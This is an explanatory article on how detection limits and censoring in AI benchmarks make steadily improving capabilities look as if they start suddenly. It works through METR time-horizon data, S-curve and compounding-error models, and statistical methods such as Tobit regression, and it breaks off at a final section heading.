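# Left-Censored AI Capability Trends and the Appearance of Sudden Onset

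## What does it mean for a capability trend to be left-censored?

A capability trend is a series of measurements of what successive AI systems can do, plotted against their release dates or the scale of their training. Forecasters fit lines to these measurements to estimate how fast AI is improving and when it will reach a given level of skill. A trend is left-censored when its early part lacks exact measurements. Early systems may have had some of the skill, but we know only that they had less than a certain amount, or that they acquired it before a certain date. "Left" refers to the low end of a scale and the early end of a timeline, which charts conventionally place on the left.

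"Left-censored" is a term from statistics. Barchard and Russell, in *Distorted correlations among censored data* (2023), define censoring as partial information, where the researcher knows that a value is no larger (or no smaller) than some limit but doesn't know the value itself. Stata's tutorial *Understanding truncation and censoring* (2016) describes a study of nicotine on furniture in smokers' homes, where the instrument could not detect contamination below a certain level. Every home under that level got the same reading, however much nicotine it had. If the researchers had returned each year to a home where nicotine was slowly building up, they would have seen a flat line and then a rise, and the date of the rise would have depended partly on the instrument. Tests of AI systems also fail to detect ability below a certain level, so a capability that improves gradually can appear to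 start suddenly.

### Models, tests and scales

An AI model is a trained program, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020). The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves "AI system" for one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface. In tests of multi-step work, the main addition is a scaffold, which *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) defines as the prompts, tools and control logic around a language model. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study from the evaluation group METR, Kwa, West and colleagues ran most of their models in a simple scaffold. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget.

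A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. HCAST, one of the benchmarks Kwa and colleagues used, has tasks ranging from looking up a fact on Wikipedia, which takes a person a minute or two, to fixing a subtle bug in a large software library, which takes an expert hours.

What forecasters want to know about is latent ability, the underlying skill that a score is meant to reflect but does not show directly. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes the relation between the two in a form that, without its subscripts, is

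$$Y = h(\theta;\, p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

Here $Y$ is the score, $\theta$ the latent ability, $h$ the version of the benchmark, $p$ the prompt or scaffold, $r$ the computing resources the tester allows, $j$ the scoring procedure and $\varepsilon$ random error. A score can therefore change while $\theta$ stays the same. For example, Kwa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 a different scaffold from most other models because it seemed to struggle with tools and feedback from its environment. The latent ability $\theta$ also may not be a single number. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which places more than 700 models on one capability scale, leaves open whether capability has one dimension or several.

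Every benchmark measures a limited range of ability. The floor is the score a system with no relevant ability gets, which is zero if it must write its own answer and 25% if it picks one of four options. The ceiling is the highest level of ability that the test can distinguish from higher ones. A benchmark is saturated when models improve until their scores bunch near full marks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) explains that the benchmark then no longer distinguishes between them. The threshold for saturation is partly a matter of choice. *The Price of Intelligence* counts one, three or six saturated benchmarks in the same data, depending on whether scores must come within 0.02, 0.05 or 0.10 of the ceiling.

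The detection limit, at the other end of the range, is the lowest level of ability that a given test can distinguish from the floor. It depends on the difficulty and number of the tasks. On a 100-problem test, a model with a 0.1% chance of solving each problem will score zero about 90% of the time, while a model with a 3% chance will score above zero about 95% of the time.

Analysts usually plot AI progress on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from one minute to two is as long as the step from four hours to eight. On this scale, steady exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. METR's time horizon is the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, a one-minute horizon grows to 32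 minutes in just under three years.

Success rates need a different scale because they cannot go below 0% or above 100%. A common choice is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% success rate has log-odds of 0, a 90% rate 2.2 and a 10% rate −2.2. The conversion stretches the ends of the range, so going from 1% to 2% adds 0.7, while going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. Neither scale can represent zero, so an analyst must drop the zero scores or replace them with an assumed small number, and either choice affects where the trend seems to start.

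### Why a series begins when it does

Sometimes nobody had written a task that early systems could do. The shortest HCAST tasks take a person about a minute, so a model that could manage only a few seconds' worth of work would fail all of them. Kwa and colleagues later wrote the Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) suite, a set of 66 single-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. One task is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password.

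In other cases the task existed but the models lacked the interface it needs. GPT-2, from 2019, could not run in METR's scaffold because its context length (the amount of text a model can take in at once) was too short, so Kwa and colleagues gave it a zero on every HCAST task without running any. GPT-3 did run, but it had trouble with tool calls, the specially formatted commands by which a model operates other software. In one transcript it used the wrong format even after being reminded of the right one. Similarly, a text-only model cannot begin a question about a photograph. Whether such a zero reflects a lack of ability depends on what the benchmark is for. If it is meant to test whether a model can do a programmer's work unaided, tool use is part of the skill, but if it is meant to test whether the model understands code, the zero may be largely an effect of the format.

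Models may also be able to use the interface and still score at or near the floor. GPT-3.5, from 2022, had an average success rate of 1% on HCAST, a rate that a smaller test could easily have recorded as zero.

The remaining reason is that nobody tested the older models, or that they can no longer be run. OpenAI has withdrawn the original GPT-3 and the 2022 versions of GPT-3.5, so Kwa and colleagues had to use substitutes that the company advertises as equivalent. Old models that remain available are tested less than new ones. *The Price of Intelligence* reports a median standard error of 0.197 for models released in 2024 and 0.097 for those released in 2026, because laboratories and leaderboards test frontier models on more benchmarks. The paper had predicted the opposite, that saturation would make its estimates least precise for the most capable models.

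Some of these gaps are easier to repair than others. If someone still has an older model, evaluators can run it on a test made after its release, which is called retrospective evaluation. If the model lacks the interface a test requires, they can use a simpler scaffold, as METR did to score GPT-2 on the SWAA tasks. If it scores at the floor, they need easier tasks. If its developer has withdrawn it, they may have to settle for a substitute.

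### Censored values, censored dates and missing models

A late start can leave three different gaps in the record, and people discussing AI progress often treat them as one. Kwa and colleagues report success rates that help distinguish them. The rates for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 come from the substitute models.

| Model | Year | HCAST | SWAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | not run | 40% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% | 65% |
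| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 1% | 95% |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 23% | 98% |
| o1 | 2024 | 54% | 100% |

GPT-3's zero on HCAST is a left-censored value. METR ran the test and got a result, but it gives only an upper bound, because GPT-3's ability at this kind of work was below the detection limit. Barchard and Russell describe the same thing in a school mathematics test, where a child who struggles with this year's material and a child who struggles with last year's both get zero on a problem too hard for most ten-year-olds. In their notation, if $X$ is the true quantity and $L$ the limit, the recorded value is $x = X$ when $X > L$ and $x = L$ otherwise. The basic mistake is to treat $L$ as a real measurement. Statistical methods such as the Tobit model treat it as a bound instead.

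The date of an event is left-censored when we know only that the event happened before a certain time. *Survival Analysis*, a set of course notes hosted by the University of Michigan, gives the example of a study of the age at which children learn a certain task. The researchers know the exact age for children who learned the task during the study. Other children could already do it when the study began, so the researchers know only that they learned it at some earlier age. *Developmental Variability in Autism Across 17 000 Autistic Individuals and 4000 Siblings* (Kuo, van der Merwe and colleagues, 2022) treats children's milestones the same way. If a child has reached a milestone by the time of assessment $t$, but the exact age is unknown, the paper codes the age as lying in the interval $(-\infty, t]$.

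One AI example is the date when a model first answered half of the SWAA questions correctly. Every 2024 model that METR ran on the suite scored 98% or more. Those scores alone would show only that some model passed 50% before 2024. METR also ran much older models, which narrows the date to between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. A test introduced after systems have mastered its contents therefore produces censored dates, rather than the censored values produced by a test that is too hard for early systems.

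Left truncation occurs when a model is missing from the record entirely because it fell below a limit or came before a start date. In Stata's example, fish smaller than the mesh of a net never enter the sample, and there is no way to tell from the catch how many there were. *Survival Models for Predictive Maintenance and Remaining Useful Life* describes a fleet of power transformers that engineers began monitoring in 1980, whose records omit units that had already failed. METR's early exploratory series was left-truncated because it covered only models released in 2023 and 2024. GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not appear in it, even as zeros.

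A truncated observation carries less information than a censored one, as *Estimation of reinforced urn processes under left-truncation and right-censoring* points out. A zero still shows that a system existed, that someone tested it and that it fell short. Truncation can also make the remaining sample misleading. Stata simulated the heights of military recruits with a true average of 65 inches, removed everyone under 64, and got an average of 67.2 from the rest. A leaderboard that listed only systems above some minimum score would also overstate the average ability of early systems, since the few it included would be unusually strong.

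But some models are missing for reasons other than left truncation. Of the 62 systems in Costa's audit, 35 have openly downloadable weights, and none of those has a METR time horizon, though many are recent and capable. They are missing because METR chose to measure other models, so a forecaster cannot treat their absence as evidence that they were too weak or too early to register.

### False impressions, and a real change that can go unseen

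Readers who take a left-censored trend at face value may form any of three false impressions. One is sudden onset. Onset is the point at which a measured capability first rises visibly above the floor, and readers can easily mistake it for the point at which the skill began. The HCAST column above shows almost no change until GPT-4.

Another is a jump, a single gain far larger than the usual step from one model to the next. HCAST scores rise by 1 percentage point from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and then by 22 points to GPT-4. On SWAA, the same two steps are 30 points and 3 points. The large gain comes at a different step on each test because the tests are sensitive to different ranges of ability. Recording early progress as zeros can also create a false impression of acceleration, meaning a lasting increase in the rate of improvement. The zeros flatten the start of the series, so the part that the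 test could measure looks steep by comparison.

It is plausible that the ability HCAST measures rose gradually before 2023, because SWAA scores, which measure a related skill, rose while HCAST scores barely moved. But the same table is also consistent with a real jump at GPT-4, since a model could get better at answering one-line questions while making little progress at working with tools for an hour.

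A late start can also hide a real acceleration. Suppose an ability doubled every twelve months until 2023 and every six months after that, and the first benchmark able to measure it appeared in 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the chart would show a straight line with a six-month doubling time, and a forecaster could not tell from it that progress had recently been half as fast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into a common scale, estimates that the best models have improved at a steady rate but allows that the trend may already have changed. It notes that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, a type trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A benchmark first run in 2025, only on that year's models, could neither confirm nor rule out such a change.

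## How can steady improvement look like a sudden start?

Even when an ability improves at a constant rate and the test never changes, a chart of scores can stay flat for several years and then climb steeply. The main cause is the shape of the curve that relates ability to score.

### The S-shaped score curve

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* models the connection as

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha(C - D)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

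Here $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha$ is a slope that is lower when the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. The function $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a chance of success. Suppose the tasks are all equally hard, $\alpha$ is 1, and capability starts five log-odds units below the benchmark's difficulty and rises by one unit a year.

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Expected score | Gain in points |
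|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 0.7% | |
| 2 | −4 | 1.8% | 1.1 |
| 3 | −3 | 4.7% | 2.9 |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 7.2 |
| 5 | −1 | 27% | 15 |
| 6 | 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 7 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 8 | 2 | 88% | 15 |

Ability rises by the same amount every year, but the yearly gain in score ranges from 1 to 23 points. On a chart that runs from 0 to 100%, the first three years look flat and the trend seems to start rising suddenly in year 4 or 5. On a log-odds scale, the same scores lie on a straight line.

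Luck can make the start look even more abrupt. On a 100-item test, the year-1 model has about a 51% chance of scoring zero, since $0.9933^{100} \approx 0.51$. For the year-2 model the chance is 16%. The yearly scores could easily be 0, 2, 5, 12 and 27, and a reader might conclude that the skill appeared in year 2, although ability had only risen by one more unit. Models of very different ability can also both score zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% although GPT-2 was much more capable.

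The rise is more gradual when the questions vary widely in difficulty. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the score goes from 8% to 73% over the same eight years of progress, and no single year adds more than about 12 points. Some scoring rules make the rise more abrupt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a model that always gives the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. The probability of the right answer could rise from 0.01 to 0.45 on every question while accuracy stayed at zero, as long as one wrong answer remained slightly more likely. A small further gain would then take accuracy to 100%. Experiments are needed to show how much this happens in real language models.

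Real benchmark histories only partly follow the S-curve. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted growth curves to the best score so far on five benchmarks and compared them by AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters (lower is better). An S-curve fitted far better than a straight line for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions (16.7 against 29.6), but only slightly better for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (25.9 against 27.0). For the mathematics benchmark MATH, the straight line fitted better (36.0 against 43.5). Each fit used only seven to ten points. A series that covers only the middle of an S will look straight, as years 5 to 7 do in the table, so a straight line on a percentage chart is weak evidence that scores rose evenly from the beginning.

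### Tasks that need every step right

Long tasks also produce a late, steep rise. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is then $p^n$. For a ten-step task, this is 0.1% when $p$ is 0.5, 2.8% at 0.7, 11% at 0.8, 35% at 0.9 and 60% at 0.95. The largest increase in $p$, from 0.5 to 0.7, raises the chance of success by less than 3 percentage points.

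In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearranged the formula to find the longest task a model can complete at a given success rate. For a 50% rate, this length is $H = \ln 0.5 / \ln p$ steps. They pointed out that $H$ can grow exponentially while gains in step accuracy shrink. The table below follows a model whose $H$ doubles five times.

| 50% horizon, in steps | Accuracy on one step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
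|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 2 | 71% | 3% | 0% |
| 4 | 84% | 18% | 0% |
| 8 | 92% | 42% | 0.02% |
| 16 | 96% | 65% | 1.3% |
| 32 | 98% | 81% | 11% |

On a one-step test, progress would seem to be slowing down. On a 100-step test, scores would stay near zero for most of the period and then rise suddenly, even though the horizon would be a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The 100-step curve has the same shape as the ten-step curve but comes 3.3 doublings later, which is almost two years at METR's doubling time of seven months.

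*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes the same model in units of time. An agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person, so doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. Under this model, the longest task an agent can do 80% of the time should be about a third as long as the longest it can do 50% of the time. METR's measurements for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave about a quarter (15 minutes against 59), which Ord considered close enough given the noise. With a seven-month doubling time, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did, so a chart that required 99% reliability would start about four years later than one that required 50%.

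These calculations assume that a model's accuracy is the same at every step, that errors are independent and that the model never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first two assumptions with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later, except for those that reason before answering.

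Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, also found that long tasks can make individual steps harder. In four experiments on two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the opening steps that both versions shared. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the longer version's prompt. Where this happens, multiplying step accuracies from a short test overestimates success on a long task, where the success rate stays near zero for longer than this formula predicts.

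Differences in difficulty between tasks have the opposite effect, making the rise more gradual because agents complete the easier tasks early. If steps succeed with probability 0.7 on half of the ten-step tasks and 0.9 on the other half, the average is still 0.8, but overall success is 19% instead of 11%. In *APPSim-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate mobile apps, GPT-5 completed 44% of tasks with up to five steps, 31% of those with six to ten and 14% of longer ones. If tasks in the middle group were about twice as long as those in the shortest, Ord's squaring rule would predict 19% for the middle group. Differences between tasks may explain why the actual score was higher. Some weaker agents did score zero, including AgentCPM-GUI on the longest tasks.

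Success falls off more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate implies, and Ord had concluded by 2026 that this is because agents' failure rates decline as a task goes on. But the same curve appears if each task has its own constant failure rate and some tasks are harder than others. Zhao argues that a curve of success against task length cannot show which explanation is right. Either way, success on long tasks should rise less abruptly than $p^n$ suggests for a uniform set of tasks.

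Checking for errors can change the result without any change in the underlying skill. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) considers a checker that catches a fraction $c$ of wrong steps and repairs a fraction $r$ of those it catches. It also flags a fraction $f$ of correct steps and damages a fraction $b$ of those. Step reliability becomes

$$p' = p(1 - fb) + (1 - p)cr$$

If the checker repairs half of all errors and raises no false alarms, a per-step reliability of 0.8 becomes 0.9, and success on ten steps goes from 11% to 35%. A forecaster who did not know about the checker could mistake this for a jump in the model's ability. The gain from checking should be largest on long tasks, but the paper presents this as a hypothesis that its data do not settle.

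### Guessing on multiple-choice tests

On a multiple-choice test, a little real ability is hard to distinguish from good luck. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026) uses a simple formula for this. If a model knows the answer to a fraction $a$ of the questions and guesses among $k$ options on the rest, then

$$\text{accuracy} = a + \frac{1 - a}{k}$$

The formula fitted four models' results well as the number of options varied up to ten ($R^2$ of at least 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit). It does not account for partial knowledge, such as being able to rule out one wrong option.

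If we take the scores in the first table as values of $a$, a four-option version of that test would give 25.5, 26.3, 28.6 and 34% in the first four years. With 100 questions, the standard error of a pure guesser's score is 4.3 points, so a model must score about 34% to be two standard errors above chance, which first happens in year 4. On the version without options, one correct answer is evidence of some ability, and the year-2 model would usually get at least one. In this example, offering options therefore delays the visible onset by about two years. A test with 10,000 questions would remove most of the delay, because its standard error would be only 0.43 points.

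Analysts often correct for guessing by rescaling scores so that chance performance becomes zero. This does not lower the detection limit. In the example, the year-1 model's corrected score would average 0.7%, with a standard error of nearly 6 points.

The real floor can also be higher than $1/k$. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision models group shapes and objects, used two three-option tests in which the right answer appeared in some positions more often than in others. A model that always picked the most common position would score 35% on one test and 39% on the other, instead of 33%. Several small models picked the same position almost every time and got exactly those scores. On a chart with its floor drawn at 33%, they would appear to have an ability they did not have.

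### Short series

A late start also shortens the series, which makes its slope less certain. When an analyst fits a straight line to scores at dates $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the variance of the slope $b$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}(b) = \frac{s^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average date and $s^2$ is the variance of the scores around the line. Kirchner (1996), in *Data Analysis Toolkit #10*, gives several equivalent forms. If the same number of models fall within half the time span, every distance from the average date halves, every squared distance falls to a quarter, and the variance quadruples.

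A shorter period usually contains fewer models as well. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, studied environmental records such as ozone measurements. They found that when data arrive at a steady rate, the standard error of a trend is roughly inversely proportional to the number of years raised to the power 3/2, so halving the number of years multiplies the variance of the estimated trend by about eight.

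Suppose ability rises by one unit a year and models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimated slope has a standard error of 0.08 with eight models released a year apart, 0.15 with eight models released six months apart, and 0.22 with four models released a year apart. Weatherhead and colleagues calculate that a correlation of 0.5 between successive errors multiplies the standard error by about 1.7. Errors may be correlated in a similar way for AI models, since a company's new model often shares data and methods with its last one.

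Detecting a change in slope is harder than estimating one slope, because the analyst must compare two estimates, each from part of the data. If the eight yearly models are split into two groups of four, the difference between the groups' slopes has a standard error of 0.32. If progress had doubled from half a unit to one unit a year between the groups, the difference would be 1.6 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of two. In simulations, the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months under moderate noise, but it also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that contained none.

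Even this comparison needs data from before the change. A series that begins later cannot show whether progress sped up or was always fast, however many models it contains. The blog post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises this objection to checking for an acceleration with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, because the oldest leading model in the index was GPT-4, from 2023. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* extended the index back to March 2022 by adding a result for GPT-3.5, but it still says the limiting factor in its analysis is the shortage of benchmarks that span enough model releases.

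The starting date of a trend can change where a safety threshold falls. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests a common warning threshold for AI companies, which a model would cross if it made AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. If progress had doubled from half a unit to one unit a year, a baseline from the recent period alone would put the threshold at 5 units a year, and one from the earlier period at 2.5. The paper recommends fixing the baseline period in advance. If the baseline moved forward during a continuous acceleration, it would keep getting steeper, and a model might never cross the threshold.

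### When a late start does no harm

Starting measurement late doesn't change the slope among the measured models if the scale is linear in ability and the analyst doesn't assign scores to the missing models. In the first table, the fitted slope on the log-odds scale is one unit a year with or without the first four years. In percentage points, it is 13 a year for the whole series, 21 for the last four years, and less than 4 for the first four. Someone comparing the two halves in percentage points would therefore see a more than fivefold acceleration in an ability that grew at a constant rate.

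Kirchner stresses that regression doesn't require the $x$ values (here, the dates) to follow any particular distribution, but does require that the true relationship is linear and that the data represent the population of interest. A series that starts in 2023 because someone wrote the test in 2023 can meet both conditions. In that case, the missing earlier years make the estimated trend less precise but don't bias it, unless the analyst fills them in with zeros or the detection limit.

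The reason a model is missing also affects the measured trend. Suppose a trend rises from −2 to 2 over five years, and two models appear each year, one scoring a unit above the trend and the other a unit below. A leaderboard that lists only models scoring −1 or above will omit the weaker model in each of the first two years. A line fitted to the remaining eight models has a slope of 0.73 instead of 1, so this kind of selection makes progress look slower than it was.

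Even an unbiased slope describes only the period it covers. Extending the line backwards to estimate when a skill began assumes that the trend was also straight before the first measurement, which is often the point in dispute.

### How a floor can hide a real change in slope

The flat stretch that makes steady progress look sudden can also hide a real acceleration. Suppose ability reaches −5.5 in year 4 and rises by one unit a year from then on. Before that, it could have risen by half a unit a year from −7 in year 1, or by one unit a year from −8.5. On a 100-item test, the accelerating history produces zeros in all of the first four years 41% of the time, and the steady history 53% of the time. Their expected scores are identical from year 5 onwards, so the test gives almost no evidence about which history is true. Items four units easier would help considerably, giving expected scores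 over the first four years of 5, 8, 12 and 18% for the accelerating history and 1, 3, 8 and 18% for the steady one.

A real slowdown can also look like a speed-up. Suppose ability rises by one unit a year from −4 to −2, then by half a unit a year until it reaches 0. The expected scores are 2, 5, 12, 18, 27, 38 and 50%. The yearly gains grow from 3 points at the start to 12 at the end, with a slight dip when the slowdown begins, even though ability is now improving half as fast. This happens because the score is moving from the flat part of the S-curve to the steep part, which more than offsets the slower progress.

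Similar distortions can occur well above the floor. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that a model may improve mainly on tasks within a certain range of difficulty. If the benchmark has no items in that range, the score may not change. Retesting helps only if the improvement covers a wider range than the largest gap between items. A benchmark made of easy and very hard questions could therefore show a long plateau while models improve steadily, followed by what looks like a second sudden start when they reach the hard questions.

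## How do statisticians handle values below a detection limit?

Chemists who monitor pollution have long had to estimate trends from data that include readings below a detection limit. Laboratories report such a reading, called a nondetect, as "less than" some amount. Some analysts replace nondetects with a number and others delete them. Both practices can distort a trend, so statisticians have developed methods that treat each nondetect as an upper bound.

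An invented series of AI systems shows the effect of each choice. The time horizon of the best system doubles every six months, from just under a second in year 0 to about an hour in year 6. The shortest task in the test takes a person one minute, so the detection limit is one minute, or 0 on a base-2 logarithmic scale of minutes.

| Year | True horizon | Log2 of minutes | Recorded value |
|---|---|---|---|
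| 0 | 0.9 seconds | −6 | below 0 |
| 1 | 3.75 seconds | −4 | below 0 |
| 2 | 15 seconds | −2 | below 0 |
| 3 | 1 minute | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 minutes | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 16 minutes | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 minutes | 6 | 6 |

The year-3 system is exactly at the limit and counts here as measured. The true trend rises by 2 units a year. By year 9 it would reach 12, a horizon of 68 hours.

### Substituting a number

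If an analyst enters the limit itself for the censored years, the series becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 6. The least-squares line through these values has a slope of 1, so the horizon seems to double once a year instead of twice. The line predicts a horizon of 3.5 hours in year 9, about a twentieth of the true value. The usual 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 0.4 to 1.6, which excludes the true slope of 2. An analyst who noticed the poor fit might fit two lines instead, with a slope of 0 up to year 3 and 2 after it, and the trend would then seem to speed up even though the true rate never changed.

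Toxicologists and environmental scientists usually replace a value below the detection limit with half the limit, or with the limit divided by √2, according to SAS's software manual *The ICLIFETEST Procedure*. An AI forecaster might instead use a very short time to represent "almost no ability". The results depend heavily on the value chosen.

| Entered for years 0–2 | Fitted slope | Year-9 forecast |
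|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.00 | 3.5 hours |
| 30 seconds | 1.21 | 6.3 hours |
| 1 second | 2.27 | 117 hours |
| 0.1 seconds | 2.98 | 842 hours |

The measurements are the same in every row. A guess of 2.4 seconds would give the right slope, but nobody could pick that number without already knowing the trend.

Helsel (2006), in *Fabricating data*, argues that researchers should generally treat substitution as unacceptable because it can hide real patterns and create false ones. Helsel (2022), in *Two Things I've Learned in 43 Years of Environmental Statistics*, gives an example of each. In a dataset with a true correlation of 0.81, replacing readings below two detection limits with half of each limit lowered the correlation to 0.55, because the replacements formed flat lines across the chart. In the other example, the concentration of a pollutant in a river stays the same for 20 years while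 the laboratory's detection limit falls. Half the limit falls too, so the substituted data show a decline that often passes a test of statistical significance.

An AI series could pick up a false pattern in the same way. If evaluators moved to tests with easier tasks over the years and entered each test's limit for the systems that scored zero, those systems would seem to get worse. For water-quality data, the Chesapeake Bay Program's *Appendix 2.6a censored data approaches* describes treating every reading below the highest limit that ever applied as censored. This removes the false trend but discards some good measurements.

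Substitution works better for some statistics than for others. Helsel reports that substituting half the detection limit gave reasonable estimates of the mean in a 1986 comparison, as long as there was only one limit. In regression, however, Thompson and Nelson found in 2003 that substitution gave slopes too close to zero and standard errors that were too small, so an analyst would be too confident in an inaccurate slope.

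### Deleting the censored years

Deleting years 0 to 2 leaves the values 0, 2, 4 and 6, which lie on a line with the true slope of 2. But real measurements scatter, and whether a system near the limit stays in the record depends on that scatter.

Suppose each value differs from the trend by a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit, which is a factor of two in the horizon. Half the time, the year-3 system then falls below the limit and disappears. When it does appear, its value is on average 0.8 too high. Amemiya (1982), in *Tobit Models*, gives the general formula. For a value $y$ with true mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ that the analyst sees only when it is above 0,

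$$E(y \mid y > 0) = \mu + \sigma\,\frac{\phi(\mu/\sigma)}{\Phi(\mu/\sigma)}$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and $\Phi$ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. In year 3, $\mu$ is 0 and the second term is 0.399/0.5, or 0.80. In year 4 it is 0.06, and after that it is negligible. The start of the line therefore rises while the end stays where it was, and the average slope over years 3 to 6 falls to about 1.75. Extending that line to year 9 gives a horizon of about 37 hours instead of 68.

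Collecting more data does not remove this error. Even with thousands of systems a year scattered around the same trend, a line fitted to those above the limit would still have a slope of about 1.78.

If the analyst instead keeps the censored values as zeros, a shortcut can correct the slope. Greene showed in 1981 that if the explanatory variable and the errors are normally distributed, the fitted slope equals the true slope multiplied by the share of observations above the limit, so dividing the fitted slope by that share gives the true slope. Amemiya calls the result remarkable but warns against using it when the explanatory variable may not be normal. The dates in the example are evenly spaced rather than normally distributed, and dividing the fitted slope of 1 by 4/7 gives 1.75, which is closer to the true slope of 2 but still too low.

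### The Tobit likelihood

The economist James Tobin met the same problem in 1958 in data on household spending. Some households had bought no durable goods, and their spending was zero whether they had nearly bought a car or had never considered it. Tobin treated spending as the visible part of an underlying quantity that could go below zero. As Amemiya recounts, Tobin fitted the model to 735 households, using the age of the head of the household and the household's savings relative to income. The economist Arthur Goldberger later named it the Tobit model because it resembles probit, a model for yes-or-no outcomes.

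The Tobit model uses a likelihood, which measures how probable the recorded data would be if a particular line and amount of noise were the true ones. For a straight-line trend with intercept $a$, slope $b$, noise $\sigma$ and detection limit $L$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(a,b,\sigma) = \prod_{\text{censored}} \Phi\!\left(\frac{L - a - bt_i}{\sigma}\right) \; \prod_{\text{measured}} \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{y_i - a - bt_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

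Here $t_i$ is the date of system $i$ and $a + bt_i$ is the height of the line at that date. Each measured system contributes a factor to the second product that is largest when the line passes through the measured value $y_i$ and shrinks with distance from it. If every system were measured, maximising this product would give the ordinary least-squares line.

A censored system has no measured $y_i$, so its term in the likelihood is the probability, given this line, that its value would fall below the limit. That probability is close to 1 if the line is far below the limit at that date, 0.5 if the line is at the limit, and close to 0 if the line is well above it.

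In the example, the true line passes through −6, −4 and −2 in the censored years. If $\sigma$ is 1, the three probabilities are almost 1, almost 1 and 0.977. The line fitted with zeros passes through −1.29, −0.29 and 0.71, so its probabilities are 0.90, 0.61 and 0.24, with a product of 0.13. It also misses the four measured values, while the true line passes through all of them. Altogether, the true line's likelihood is about 100 times as high.

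A computer can find the best line with the EM algorithm. As Amemiya explains, the algorithm predicts each censored value from the current line, given that the value lies below the limit, and then refits the line as if the predictions were measurements. If it starts from the line with a slope of 1, it predicts −1.5, −0.9 and −0.6 for years 0 to 2, and the refitted line has a slope of 1.24. Another round gives 1.39, and the slope eventually settles at 2.02 if $\sigma$ stays fixed at 1. So the algorithm also fills in the missing values, but it derives them from the trend and revises them until the two agree. A full fit also estimates $\sigma$ and allows for the uncertainty of each prediction.

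With so few points, noise can still push a Tobit slope well away from the true value of 2. If the year-3 system scored 0.8 and the later ones were exactly on trend, deletion would give a slope of 1.76 and Tobit 1.84. The Tobit slope is steeper because the deletion line passes through −1.2 in year 2, close enough to the limit that a system on that line would have had a 12% chance of registering. If the year-3 system instead fell below the limit, deletion would give 2 and Tobit 2.36. Tobit is preferable because of how it performs in larger samples. With thousands of systems a year, its slope would approach 2, while the deletion slope would stay near 1.78.

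Censored years are evidence against a trend line that passes above the limit when systems were scoring zero, but they hardly distinguish a line that passes through −4 from one that passes through −40. So they mostly rule out slopes that are too shallow. Helsel shows a similar effect in data on mercury in fish, where the nondetects occur only among light fish and so strengthen the evidence that heavier fish contain more mercury.

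An analyst who knows only whether each system exceeded the detection limit can use the probit model. This model estimates the slope divided by $\sigma$ but cannot separate the two. The analyst can therefore estimate the year when the trend crossed the limit, but not its slope in doublings per year.

### When the assumptions fail

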